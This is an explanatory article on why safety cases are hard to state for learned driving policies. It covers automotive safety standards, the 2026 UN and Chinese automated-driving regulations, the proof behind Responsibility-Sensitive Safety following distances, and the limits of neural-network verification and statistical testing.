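# Why it is hard to state a safety case for a learned driving policy

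## What a safety case must say, and what a learned driving system is

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for railways, aircraft and medical devices, and in several of these industries a regulator certifies a system only after accepting the argument. To bring cars to market, manufacturers have mostly instead tested them against fixed requirements for brakes, lights and crash protection, and left the driving to a licensed person.

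Automated vehicles have no such person to rely on. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Vehicles of this kind rely heavily on neural networks. A neural network is a program with very many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by fitting them to examples. Nobody writes the rule it uses to distinguish a cyclist from a signpost. A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a planned path or control commands. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles and put the safety case at their centre, so many manufacturers will soon have to write a safety case for a policy that nobody specified line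 by line.

### The form of the argument

Automotive standards define the safety case in more than one way (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions of vehicle electronics, describes an argument whose evidence comes from the "work products of activities during development", meaning engineers' analyses, reviews and test reports. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, takes its wording from British military procurement and requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In practice, well-kept documentation can go a long way towards meeting the ISO definition, whereas the UL definition requires an explanation of why the documented evidence shows that the system is safe.

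*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of that explanation with the Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams. The parts are claims, the context in which each claim holds, strategies (the reasons for splitting one claim into several) and evidence. The safety case's writer splits a top claim into more detailed ones until each links directly to evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses the same procedure. An invented example, a driverless shuttle bus, is enough to show the form.

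| Part | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Release 12 of the shuttle's driving system poses no unreasonable risk to people on or near the route | The sub-claims below |
| Context | A 6 km loop between a station and a hospital; at most 40 km/h; daylight; no snow or ice | Route survey, weather records |
| Strategy | Argue over each hazard in turn | Hazard analysis |
| Sub-claim A | The shuttle stops for pedestrians who step into its path | Track tests with dummies, simulation, recordings from the loop |
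| Sub-claim B | A failed sensor or brake circuit leads to a safe stop | Tests with deliberately induced faults |
| Sub-claim C | The shuttle does not carry passengers outside the stated context | Tests of the route boundary and the weather check |
| Sub-claim D | The operator finds and investigates dangerous events in service | Monitoring procedure, audit report |

Sub-claim A needs splitting again, into how far away the shuttle must detect a pedestrian and whether its neural network does so. At 40 km/h the shuttle covers 11.1 metres a second. With half a second of delay it travels 5.6 m before the brakes act, and at a deceleration of 5 m/s² it needs another 12.3 m to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It therefore has to detect the pedestrian at least 18 m away. A reviewer can check this calculation and repeat it for a wet road with a lower deceleration. But no equation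 can establish that the network does detect pedestrians at 18 m. The team has results only for the pedestrians in its tests, and the claim has to cover everyone else who will ever cross that road.

Loba and colleagues follow earlier work in separating the risk argument, which covers how the design reduces each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. The shuttle's recordings belong to the risk argument, while the question of how well recordings made in July apply to a wet morning in November belongs to the confidence argument. Much of the case for a learned component depends on the confidence argument. Loba and colleagues also want separate branches for compliance with law, conformance with voluntary standards, context and the soundness of the argument itself. They split the risk argument into one part about the product and one about the process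 that produced it. A good process argument (trained staff, reviewed data, a working safety culture) can show that errors are less likely, but it can't establish a detection distance.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

The top claim in the example has the usual form. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". *Risk Management Core* (2023) writes the claim as an inequality, actual risk < unreasonable risk, for a driving system within its stated operating conditions. Engineers have to estimate the actual risk, but they cannot measure what counts as unreasonable, which is a social judgement.

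The definition has broadened as vehicles have taken on more of the driving. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat has usually not malfunctioned in that sense, because it is working exactly as its training left it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification was incomplete or the technology has limits. Most of the interesting hazards for a learned driving policy are of this type.

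Koopman and Widen observe that the industry tends to analyse hazards one at a time and to call the vehicle safe once none of them poses an unreasonable risk alone, although forty tolerable risks may add up to an intolerable one. UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risks. The standard also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means for that vehicle, so two manufacturers can both claim safety and mean different things by it.

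Regulators commonly set the threshold by comparison with people. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving take human driving performance as the baseline. Only the EU text ties the comparison to the conditions in which the system operates, which matters because human crash rates are very different on a motorway at noon and in a city centre at night. Koopman and Widen doubt that being safer than human drivers on average is enough. Their evidence includes 74 incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department, many of which involved robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Nobody showed definitively that the interference had injured anyone, so a comparison of injury rates would miss it, and 11 of the incidents happened around one small, poor district.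 Their objection seems right as far as it goes, because a top claim about average harm does not specify who bears the risk and omits indirect harm, such as that caused by delaying a fire engine.

### The driving system, the driving task and the operating conditions

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 3 system may prompt a person in the vehicle to take over, while a Level 4 system must operate without relying on anyone to do so. If something goes wrong and no person takes over, the ADS stops the vehicle in the least dangerous place it can reach. Driver assistance that a person must supervise constantly is not an ADS, and the new UN rules do not cover it.

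The driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, so it excludes choosing the destination. It covers operational functions, such as steering and braking, and tactical ones, such as deciding when to change lane or whether to wait for an oncoming car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* uses this division. A working document on GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle-regulation papers, divides the same task into sensing and perception, then planning and decision, then control.

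The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the ADS to operate. In the shuttle example, it is the context row. The draft UN text requires the manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic the vehicle will meet, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft. A pilot is supposed to notice when the weather has become too bad for the aircraft, but with no driver, the ADS itself must detect that it is leaving its ODD. Enforcing the boundary therefore becomes part of the safety case (sub-claim C).

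### Three designs

Many automated vehicles use a chain of separate modules. Perception takes in camera, radar and laser data and produces a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction assigns each object a few possible paths over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a path for the vehicle, often by scoring candidates on collision risk, comfort, progress and obedience to traffic rules. A controller turns that path into steering and braking. Perception is learned in practically all such vehicles, and prediction in most. Engineers traditionally wrote the planner by hand and chose the weight of each term in the score, but developers increasingly train the planner too. The controller is usually a set of equations.

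This structure helps a safety case because the argument can follow the chain of modules. Sub-claim A splits into claims about detecting the pedestrian, predicting the next step and braking, and engineers can compare each module's output with what was on the road. They can also trace a mistake to a particular module. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that crashed into the rear half of an articulated bus. The system had detected the rear half, but its tracking function followed the front half and ignored the rest. But the planner can use only what the list contains. If the list doesn't record that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner can't take it into account.

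In a pure end-to-end design, one learned network turns sensor data into driving output, typically a series of points that the vehicle should pass through in the next few seconds. A hand-written controller may then follow that path. In an October 2026 paper for the UN talks, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegation described such systems as a single AI model that performs the entire task from perception to decision-making. The delegation said that they respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps, but that engineers see little of how they reach a decision, have trouble reproducing their behaviour and struggle to find the root cause after a crash. Sub-claim A can no longer be split, because no part of the network outputs "pedestrian, 18 m". The team therefore has to test stopping for pedestrians as one behaviour, over every combination of person, light, road and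 traffic that might affect it.

The remaining design tries to keep the benefits of both. Developers build networks for perception, prediction and planning, connect them and train them together, so that an error in the final path also adjusts the perception network. In outline the training procedure minimises

total error = path error + *a* × object error + *b* × prediction error

where *a* and *b* are weights that the developers choose. All the stages are learned. The vehicle still produces object lists and predicted paths for engineers to inspect, although developers often call this design end-to-end too, because the training runs from sensor input to driving output. How much the readable outputs are worth as evidence depends on the wiring. The stages commonly pass each other long internal lists of numbers that hold more than the readable output. A correct object list then shows that the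 perception network found the pedestrian. It does not establish that the planner braked because of that pedestrian, and it might have reacted to the car in front.

### Why someone has to write the claim down

For driver assistance, manufacturers could largely rely on collecting the documents that the standards require. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that this is not enough for an ADS, and notes that courts will re-examine the safety reasoning in liability cases. Loba and colleagues explain that nobody can fully specify a public road in advance, so the requirements and the tests derived from them are incomplete. Some risk remains whatever the developers do. Someone has to argue that this risk is tolerable, and the test reports don't contain that argument.

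The law increasingly requires a safety case. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set performance requirements and tests, and also require the manufacturer to show in documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, took the same approach worldwide, adopting one set of rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not require members to recognise each other's approvals. The Straits Times reported that the vote on No. 185 was unanimous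 and that 13 countries voted for No. 26.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the global regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

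Both texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, which auditors inspect, and to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The manufacturer must also document a safety case and keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in service. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The behavioural requirements in the January draft are correspondingly broad. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements to go with it. The manufacturer must therefore work out what detection distance or failure rate would satisfy the requirement, and the approval authority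 must judge whether the reasoning holds. The texts will also change. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

China has gone further in making the approach binding. On 30 July 2026 it published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, that applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Carmakers must file a safety dossier before launch. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) mentions a 17-page appendix on how to compile it. The authorities will audit the dossier but also require a third party to run confirmatory tests, with scenarios fitted to Chinese traffic, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

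In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case does not fit easily into this system, so NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for one year of comments, and its proposed topics include a chapter on safety cases. The guidance will replace a 2017 document, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.

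Engineers writing a safety case for a learned driving policy must make a claim about everything the vehicle will do within its operational design domain (ODD), but they have no specification from which to derive that claim. The policy's behaviour depends on the situations and responses in its training data, and they learn about it mainly by testing samples. They must then argue from those samples to situations that were in neither the training data nor the tests, and the next round of training will replace the policy.

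## How hand-written components are assured, and what is missing when the component is learned

Engineers have long made reliable claims about situations they never tested by deriving a component's behaviour from the written rules or equations it follows. Components that can be analysed this way are called analytic, while those whose behaviour is fitted to data by a training procedure are called data-driven. Most automated vehicles contain both, but the standards for automotive software were developed for analytic components, and several steps in those standards have no counterpart for a trained network.

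### A following distance with a proof

How closely may one car follow another? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, answered this as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from the company Mobileye. They began with a single lane in which nobody reverses. The car in front may brake hard at any moment. The car behind needs some time to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is then

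*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Weakest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
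| *B* | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car covers 10 m during the response time, plus 0.25 m because it is accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.125 m to stop, while the front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40.4 m.

The formula compares only stopping points, so the proof also has to rule out a collision before the cars stop. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Induction extends this to a whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off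 while the gap is too small.

The resulting claim is that, for all speeds *v* and *w* and every gap of at least *d*, the rear car does not hit the front car if the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *B* and the rear car responds as described. This covers a car at 23.7 m/s behind one at 19.2 m/s, even if nobody has ever tested that combination on a track.

The claim depends on its assumptions, all of which are stated explicitly. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. It stops in 20 m, and a rear car that kept exactly the required gap could hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Raising *B* makes the claim hold more often but also lengthens the required gap. Setting *B* to infinity raises the gap in the example to 65.4 m, because the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could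 not flow under that rule, and they want regulators to set the values. This leaves a narrow empirical question, how hard cars brake, which engineers can investigate separately from the software.

Each new traffic situation needs its own definition and proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, states separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other. In the head-on case both cars must brake. If both are travelling at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the required gap is 130.75 m. The rules do not depend on how a planner works, so engineers can also use them to check the paths a learned planner proposes.

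### From requirement to coverage test

ISO 26262 sets out steps for turning a proof about an equation into evidence about the program in the car. Its part on software follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements into a design and then into code, then test the result against each of those levels in turn.

The work starts from a hazard, here a collision with the car ahead. The team grades its risk by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The safety goal inherits the hazard's grade and passes it on to the requirements. Higher grades require more rigour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give error handling as an example. The standard highly recommends graceful degradation, meaning continued operation with reduced functions, from level C upwards, and adds independent parallel redundancy at level D.

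The requirement for the following-distance component is that the car brakes whenever the gap is smaller than *d*. A designer might split the component into one unit that reads the speeds and the gap, one that computes *d* and one that requests braking. The central code is short (`r` stands for *ρ*):

```
d = v*r + 0.5*a*r^2 + (v + a*r)^2/(2*b) - w^2/(2*B)
if d < 0 then d = 0
if gap < d then brake at b or harder
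```

A reviewer can check these lines against the derivation term by term. Suppose a programmer has swapped `b` and `B`. In the example, the formula then gives −12.2 m, which the second line turns into zero, so the program would let the car drive at 72 km/h with no gap to the car ahead. The mistake is easy to see in the code, and a single test at 20 m/s would also expose it.

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every decision both ways, which three tests achieve here. With both cars at 20 m/s, the program must brake at a gap of 39 m but not at 42 m. In the third test, a car at 5 m/s follows one at 20 m/s, which makes the formula negative and so exercises the second line. Three tests would be poor evidence alone, but they are useful because the code has the same structure as the problem, so a line that no test has reached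 indicates either an untested requirement or code that no requirement calls for. The tests and the review give reason to believe that the program computes the equation, and the proof extends the claim to every speed that the tests left out.

ISO 26262 does not establish that the equation was the right one, so a flawless implementation of a bad rule passes every step above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call what the standard covers functional safety, and the soundness of the driving decision nominal safety. For the following-distance equation, the proof provides the evidence of nominal safety that the standard does not.

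### The same steps with a pedestrian detector

Sub-claim A in the shuttle example depends on a network that detects pedestrians at 18 m or more. At this level, the requirement is easy to write and to trace to a hazard. The next step in the V-model would refine it until a programmer could implement it, which requires a definition of "pedestrian". The definition must include a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and someone half hidden behind a van, but exclude a figure on an advertising poster. Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that some perception functions may be impossible to specify completely. People recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly by rules and partly by examples, and the examples cannot all be turned into rules.

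Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues suggest that a detector could discard any supposed pedestrian taller than nine feet. This would remove some false alarms, but it would not find pedestrians the network had missed. Standards for industrial sensors go further and define person detection through measurable quantities, such as how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a tolerance. That can work on a factory floor, where it is acceptable for a machine to stop for anything of roughly the right size, but a shuttle that did the same would stop for litter bins.

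A learned component also lacks a traceable link from requirement to implementation. If the team decides that the detector must handle wheelchair users better, it adds pictures of wheelchair users to the training data. Training then adjusts a large share of the network's weights (the adjustable values inside it), and no particular weight represents the wheelchair requirement the way `B` represents the assumption about the front car's brakes. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes how safety measures can then interfere with each other. Engineers normally design measures to avoid this interference and then test each one separately. But data added to reduce one risk may weaken the network's behaviour on another, and nobody can isolate the effect by reading the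 model. Salay and colleagues regard the network's architecture of layers and connections as a general machine for executing whatever training produces. It does not divide the task into parts as the three units of the following-distance component do.

Code review still works for some of the software. A neural network runs on ordinary libraries that multiply and add numbers, and engineers can develop and inspect these under the existing standards. But the network's weights determine how it responds to a pedestrian, and a reviewer who reads that one of a million weights is 0.0173 has no basis for calling it right or wrong. Reviewers can examine the training pictures and their labels instead. This is worthwhile because wrong labels are a major cause of errors, but even perfect data do not guarantee that training produced the intended behaviour.

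Code coverage fails for a learned network because it is too easy to achieve. In a typical image network, a single picture of an empty road runs every line of the program. The only decisions are usually of the type "if this sum is negative, use zero", and among many thousands of such sums, some will be negative and some will not. That one picture therefore gives 100% coverage, and would do so even if the network's weights were random numbers.

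A learned component that takes images as input cannot be tested on every possible image. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values, each with 256 possible levels, which makes about 10^29,592 different images. The following-distance component also has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, but its equation relates them, so tests on some inputs are evidence about the others. Training adjusts a network to fit its training examples as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so good results on those examples are not evidence that it will perform well on others.

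Salay and colleagues made this comparison systematically in 2017, using the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Its software part listed 75 techniques, 34 of which applied to individual software units. For each of the 34, they asked whether engineers could use it on a machine-learning component directly, after adaptation, or not at all. Engineers could use boundary-value testing directly. They could also use fault injection directly, since they can break connections in a network or change weights at random and observe the result. Code walk-throughs needed adaptation. About 40% of the unit-level techniques could not be used at all, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a trained model.

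The percentage gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a walk-through, so which techniques still apply to a learned component is more informative than how many do. Most of those that still apply check the component's outputs for chosen inputs without examining how it works inside. Many of those that do not apply help a reader understand code, which lets an engineer predict what it will do in an untested case. The strongly recommended techniques that still apply also belong mostly to the lower risk grades.

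They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only in individual components and discourage end-to-end designs, which lack the stable hierarchy of parts that the standard assumes. They also recommended that the standard define techniques by their purpose, so that a requirement for clarity could replace a rule about variable names. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) extended the analysis to each requirement in the software part of the standard and proposed additional ones where it found gaps. By 2026, however, end-to-end driving systems were a subject of the UN talks, and the standards bodies had mostly dealt with learned components in new documents alongside ISO 26262.

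### What the newer standards put in place of these steps

ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, focuses on situations that expose a limit of the technology, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. It sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers then try to find unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from the known ones. This approach suits a pedestrian detector much better than a search for malfunctions does. But no equation gives a complete list of scenarios, so the team can never show that it has finished searching.

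ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is not specific to cars, sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards can handle it. In Class I, the existing standards are sufficient. In Class II, they meet only some of the safety requirements, but engineers can identify additional methods to meet the rest. For Class III, no adequate set of methods was known when the report was published. One component can span several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network belong to Class I, while the report says deep-learning models more likely belong to Class II or III. The report also grades how the AI is used, from making automated decisions in a safety function down to having no influence on one. A pedestrian detector that triggers braking falls at the most demanding level.

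For Class II, the Bureau of Indian Standards text replaces the link from requirement to code with a link from hazard to data, because "what is not in the data cannot be learned." Suppose the shuttle's hazard analysis includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The team first confirms that the data contain this situation. It then checks whether the test cases include enough of each reasonable variation, such as children, wheelchair users, dusk and rain. Finally, it tests whether the results stay stable when an image changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

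ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies these ideas to road vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to cover their limitations. It gives datasets a life cycle much like that of software, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the sources for the AI safety requirements include a definition of the input space and any weaknesses that appear in operation. The list of requirements may therefore grow after the vehicle is in service, which is normal for an AI component but would be a sign of trouble for the following-distance component.

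The document does not specify how good a detector has to be. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product, so each project must write its own assurance argument. Assurance processes for machine learning, such as AMLAS, offer templates for these arguments. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves most of the difficulty to the people who write and assess the safety case. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026, so it may change.

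How well it works depends on the component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it for a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, while ISO 26262 still governs the parts outside the AI system. Charge is a physical quantity, so engineers can write a requirement such as "within 3% of the true value" without defining a human category such as "pedestrian". At the other extreme, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument about late steering commands. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. A pedestrian detector falls between these cases because its category is fuzzy but its task is narrow.

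### The statistical claim

All this work leads to a different kind of claim, which bounds how often the detector fails but does not guarantee that it will detect any particular pedestrian. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test. The observed miss rate is 0.2%, and ordinary sampling statistics give 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below 0.3%. In general, the claim is that the error rate is at most *p*, with a stated level of confidence, for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases.

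The claim of less than 0.3% is also about an average. If 100 of the 10,000 people use wheelchairs and all 20 misses are among them, the detector misses one wheelchair user in five, but the overall claim is still true. Teams can report results for such groups separately, but only for groups that somebody thought of. The phrase "drawn in the same way" is the other weak point. Salay and colleagues warn that safety-critical cases are often rarer than other cases, so even a representative dataset may contain very few of them.

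An error rate still has to be converted into a risk to people on the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done this and set a target for the AI component, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. The conversion is hard because errors cluster. At ten images a second, a detector with a miss rate of 0.2% would overlook a pedestrian for a full second with a probability of about 10^−27 if the misses were independent. They are not, because something that causes a miss, such as a dark coat, can be present in all ten images. The true probability could be anywhere between 10^−27 and 0.2%, and it can't be determined from the miss rate for single images.

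Even the best analytic component depends on empirical claims of this type. The proof about following distance uses the true gap and the true speeds, but the car has only measurements, which a learned network helps produce in many vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove properties of planning but propose to validate sensing on recorded data, with at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. Whether two networks with similar training are independent is also an empirical question.

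A statistical claim may still be the right one to accept. Nobody has written an analytic pedestrian detector that works, and Salay and colleagues suggest that such functions may require machine learning. But a safety case should not word a low error rate like the following-distance claim, as if it held for every pedestrian.

### What neural-network verification proves

Researchers in one field prove statements about trained networks that hold for every input in a set. The property they usually try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image it classifies correctly if no combination of changes to the image's colour values, each no larger than a small amount *ε*, alters the classification. A verification tool proves this, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

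A simple example is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that computes the score max(0, *x* + *y*) − max(0, *x* − *y*) and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.65. If *x* can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and *y* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, then *x* + *y* is between 1.3 and 1.7, and *x* − *y* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which is too low to prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. This bound is lower than necessary because it combines the lowest sum with the highest difference, and no single input produces both. If the tool cuts each range in half and treats the four resulting boxes separately, the lowest bound over all of them is 0.7. This proves that every input in the original region yields "pedestrian", without testing any of them individually. Leading tools combine the same kind of splitting with much tighter bounds, and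 run on graphics processors.

An annual competition shows what is feasible in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 sets of problems with 3,618 questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous edition had eight teams. α,β-CROWN took first place in 2026. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it, so the scoring penalizes errors heavily, with 10 points for a correct answer and a loss of 150 for an incorrect one.

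| Network in the 2026 competition | Adjustable values | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Required outputs for ranges of flight states |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Same sign for five sizes of change around each test image |
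| VGGNet-16 for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class when between one pixel and all pixels change |

The largest of these networks, VGGNet-16, is very large for formal proof, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Only 18 of the competition's questions concern it, and some of those involve changing just one pixel. Transformers, a common type of network in current AI, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. The people who proposed the organisers' two examples deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep. These examples classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, which is too low to be useful in a vehicle. Many verification methods also reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples that lie very close to a boundary.

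These proofs cover more images than any test could. For the vision transformers, changing each of the 3,072 colour values by at most one step out of 255 produces up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466. A proof covers all of them, but they would all look the same to a person. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a pale wall, some values along the edge of the coat may change by 150 steps or more, which puts the new image far outside the region the proof covers. An image of a different pedestrian is even further outside that region.

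The traffic-sign network for 64-by-64-pixel images recognised 96.5% of German signs but only 81.5% of Chinese ones, although the test used only classes of sign that exist in the German set. Even if a tool proved the network robust around every German test image, that drop could not be inferred from the proofs.

Verification works much better when the inputs have physical meaning. The collision-avoidance network has only five inputs, so engineers can specify a range of flight states and seek a proof that covers all of it. The 2026 competition also includes a small adaptive cruise control problem, and the developers of CORA, one of the participating tools, describe using it on networks that control a car while keeping a safe distance over a period of time. For such a learned controller, verification can produce a claim with the same form as the one about following distance. The pedestrian detector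 is therefore hard to verify partly because it is learned, but more because nobody can describe, in terms of pixels, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak, who proposed another of the competition's problems, partly solve this problem. They train a second network to generate camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance. The tool then tries to prove that the distance estimated from each image is close to the distance used to generate it. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from the given ranges. Sampling is still needed to judge whether those images include what a camera would record on a real road, so the argument still relies on a statistical claim, now about the generated images. The technical report on functional safety similarly concludes that formal proof is possible for parts of an AI application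 but hardly for the whole.

The table sets out the two kinds of assurance side by side, with the following-distance component and the pedestrian detector as examples.

| | Analytic component: following distance | Data-driven component: pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | An equation and the code that computes it | Training data, the training procedure and the resulting weights |
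| Requirement | Complete for the stated traffic situation | Partial: measurable limits, with examples for the rest |
| Traceability | From each requirement to lines of code | From each hazard to a group of data |
| Review | Engineers compare the code with the derivation | Engineers examine data, labels and process |
| Testing | Confirms that the code matches the equation | Estimates an error rate from samples |
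| Formal proof | Covers all states that meet the assumptions | Covers small neighbourhoods of individual images |
| Form of the claim | For every state that meets the listed assumptions, the property holds | For cases drawn like the test cases, the error rate is at most *p*, with stated confidence |
| Typical way for the claim to fail | An assumption is false, such as the limit on the front car's braking | The road differs from the sample, or errors cluster in one group of people |

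## How training data determines what a driving policy does

Two teams that train a planner for the same task get different behaviour, because each policy is the output of a training procedure whose inputs differ:

policy = Train(data, objective, seed)

The data are recorded or simulated driving situations. The objective is the number that training minimises or maximises. The seed starts the random number generator, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. "Train" also covers the network's architecture and the training schedule, which developers often hold fixed while they vary the rest.

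In 2026 the usual way to train an end-to-end driving policy was still behaviour cloning, according to Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. The data are recordings of people driving, and the objective is the average difference (the loss) between the policy's output and what the person did. If the recordings contain several types of situation, then

average loss = *p*₁ × loss₁ + *p*₂ × loss₂ + *p*₃ × loss₃ + …

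where each *p* is the share of the examples that belong to that type. Suppose 100 of 10 million examples show a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, so their share is 0.00001. Even if the policy's loss on them is fifty times the average, they contribute only 0.05% of the total. A slight improvement in ordinary lane keeping would reduce the total by more than perfect behaviour at the van. A situation with a share of zero drops out of the sum altogether, so the objective rates every response to it as equally good. The network still computes a path when that situation occurs. Which path it computes depends on how the other examples happened to shape the weights.

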